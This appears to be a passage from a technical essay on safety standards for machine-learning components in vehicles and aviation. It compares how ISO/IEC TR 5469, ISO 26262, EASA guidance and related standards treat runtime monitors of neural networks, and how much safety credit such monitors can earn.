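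ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (January 2024), the international edition of TR 5469, is a technical report. It offers guidance but contains no requirements, so a team can't claim compliance with it. It describes three architectures: a conventional fallback, a supervisor that restricts the network to safe actions, and redundant networks with a vote. It also suggests four things to consider when developing a monitor: which faults it detects, how these become visible at runtime, how its performance compares with that of other monitors, and what the system does after an alarm.

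The report sorts AI by how well engineers can establish its safety. Class I technology can follow existing standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. A second scale describes how the system uses the AI.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example with a sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, can make automated decisions | The network sets the car's maximum speed |
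| A2 | Part of a safety system, makes no automated decisions | A learned monitor reports faults for diagnosis |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development | A network helps engineers select test images |
| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A conventional limiter checks the network's reading |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | The network only displays the limit to the driver |

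The examples are interpretations, and the right level depends on the design. At level D, existing standards are sufficient for any class of AI. Adding a conventional monitor doesn't automatically put the network at level D, because the monitor still has to act on every wrong reading. TR 5469 assigns level C to AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and it identifies no sufficient methods for Class III technology at that level. A team that adds a monitor therefore still needs some evidence about the network, including how often it is wrong.

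TR 5469 allows the monitor to be a neural network itself, but the team has to justify how independent it is from the network it monitors. The report suggests using different algorithms, training data and hardware. One of its examples, a simpler "student" network trained on the main network's outputs, offers little independence. If the main network reads dirty 30 signs as 80, the student may learn to do the same unless labelled data correct the error.

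A learned monitor can also fail silently, like the component it checks, and engineers can't fully specify or inspect it. SMIRK's monitor, a neural network that wrongly rejected thousands of pedestrians in simulation, needed its own tests and its own place in the safety case. A team could add a conventional check on the learned monitor, but the safety claim would then depend on that check and apply only to the errors it covers.

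TR 5469 mentions softmax, dropout and ensembles as sources of uncertainty estimates, but warns that "classifiers often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". It accepts statistical evidence for Class II and Class III technology on the assumption that the test data are similar enough to the data in use. It suggests overrepresenting rare events in the data when their consequences are serious.

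A successor that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, lists a start date of February 2025 and a scope that includes conventional safety functions around AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 3, shows that the comment period on a committee draft of application examples closed on 11 April 2026. Drafts can still change, so a team shouldn't rely on them to claim credit for a monitor.

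### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or work with them. Applicants should monitor whether inputs stay within the approved operating domain and outputs stay within performance limits. If other evidence leaves too much risk, they can add a further layer of protection, such as a monitor that disconnects the network and hands over to a conventional backup. The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA began a formal consultation on rules for trustworthy AI with its proposal NPA 2025-07.

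SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, for aircraft products that use machine learning. The standard was still a draft in 2025. Even after publication, a standard like this counts toward certification only once regulators accept it as a way to show compliance.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* sorts monitors for vision-based landing by what they examine. In addition to OOD monitors, it describes operating-domain monitors, which check whether conditions are within the approved range, and out-of-model-scope monitors, which look for unusual internal activity or outputs in the network. The distinction is useful for certification because each type needs different evidence. For example, engineers can test a check on altitude and distance from the runway like any other instrument,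 while testing an OOD monitor requires images from outside the training distribution, which nobody can sample representatively.

Aviation safety targets also limit how much a monitor can contribute. For large aircraft, a failure condition that could cause a catastrophe must have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. In the landing study, the three types of monitor together rejected about half of the network's errors, which only halves the error rate. Even a monitor that caught 99% would reduce it by a factor of 100, so the network, the backup and the crew would have to provide the rest of the reduction.

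### How much credit a monitor should earn

Salay and Czarnecki would let teams use the existing mechanisms for learned components, within the limits of what they can specify. This is reasonable for range checks, maps and physical rules, but it doesn't establish how many errors such a check catches. Salay and colleagues also doubt that more training data alone can make the error rate low enough at high ASILs, so they want the standard to require fault tolerance. Their argument implies that monitors are necessary, but it doesn't show that any particular monitor is good enough.

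Burton's approach would also give quantitative credit to uncertainty estimates and OOD detection, provided that the team measures their detection rate for each class of error. Its advantage is that more effective monitors receive more credit. It also exposes gaps, because an error class with no effective monitor receives no credit, even if the monitor performs well on average. However, the reliability of the calculation depends on the quality of the test data.

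A stricter position would give a learned monitor no credit until the team has tested it under the changes it is likely to meet. One reason is Yang and Wang's objection that uncertainty estimates and OOD detectors depend on the model and dataset and give no deterministic guarantees. A stronger reason comes from the tests by Jaeger and colleagues. An assessor who assumed that the confidence score for tissue slides would keep its original detection rate at new hospitals would have been badly wrong, even though that rate was measured correctly.

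The stricter position is more convincing for learned monitors, because a change in conditions can affect both the network and its monitor. A team can still use Burton's method under this position by applying his calculation separately to snow, new cameras and new types of sign, and claiming only the credit that each test supports. A conventional check needs similar tests wherever it depends on data that can change, such as a map or the network's own output. Its advantage is that engineers can often work out in advance which changes will make it fail.

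### Standards compared

| Standard and status | Kind of failure | Credit possible | Evidence asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, hardware (second edition, 2018) | Random hardware faults | Diagnostic coverage as a percentage | Failure rates and the effectiveness of each diagnostic, for example from fault injection |
| ISO 26262, software (second edition, 2018) | Systematic faults | No percentage; a lower ASIL for the network through decomposition | Rigorous development of the monitor, and independence from the network |
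| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functional insufficiencies | A lower residual risk, with no fixed percentage | Acceptance criteria and validation targets; Burton adds detection rates for each error class |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) | Insufficient performance and malfunctions of AI in road vehicles | Part of the safety argument, with no fixed credit in the official summary | Requirements for the AI system, data quality, testing and an overall argument |
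| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Any hazard of a vehicle without human supervision | Whatever the safety case justifies | Acceptable data, sound testing, robustness to variation and indicators in use |
| IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) | Hardware and systematic faults in industrial safety systems | Diagnostic coverage for hardware; software methods without percentages | Established methods for conventional monitors |
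| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (January 2024) | Failures of AI in or around safety functions | None directly, because it is only guidance | Independence of a learned monitor, and statistics from data similar to those in use |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (Part 3 a committee draft in April 2026) | Same field as TR 5469 | None while in draft | Requirements still in preparation |
| EASA concept paper (second issue, March 2024) and NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Failures of machine learning that assists or works with people in aviation | An additional layer of protection, agreed case by case | Monitoring of inputs and outputs, and a safety assessment of the remaining risk |
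| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 (in draft in 2025) | Failures of aircraft products that use machine learning | None until published and accepted by regulators | A controlled development process; details depend on the final text |
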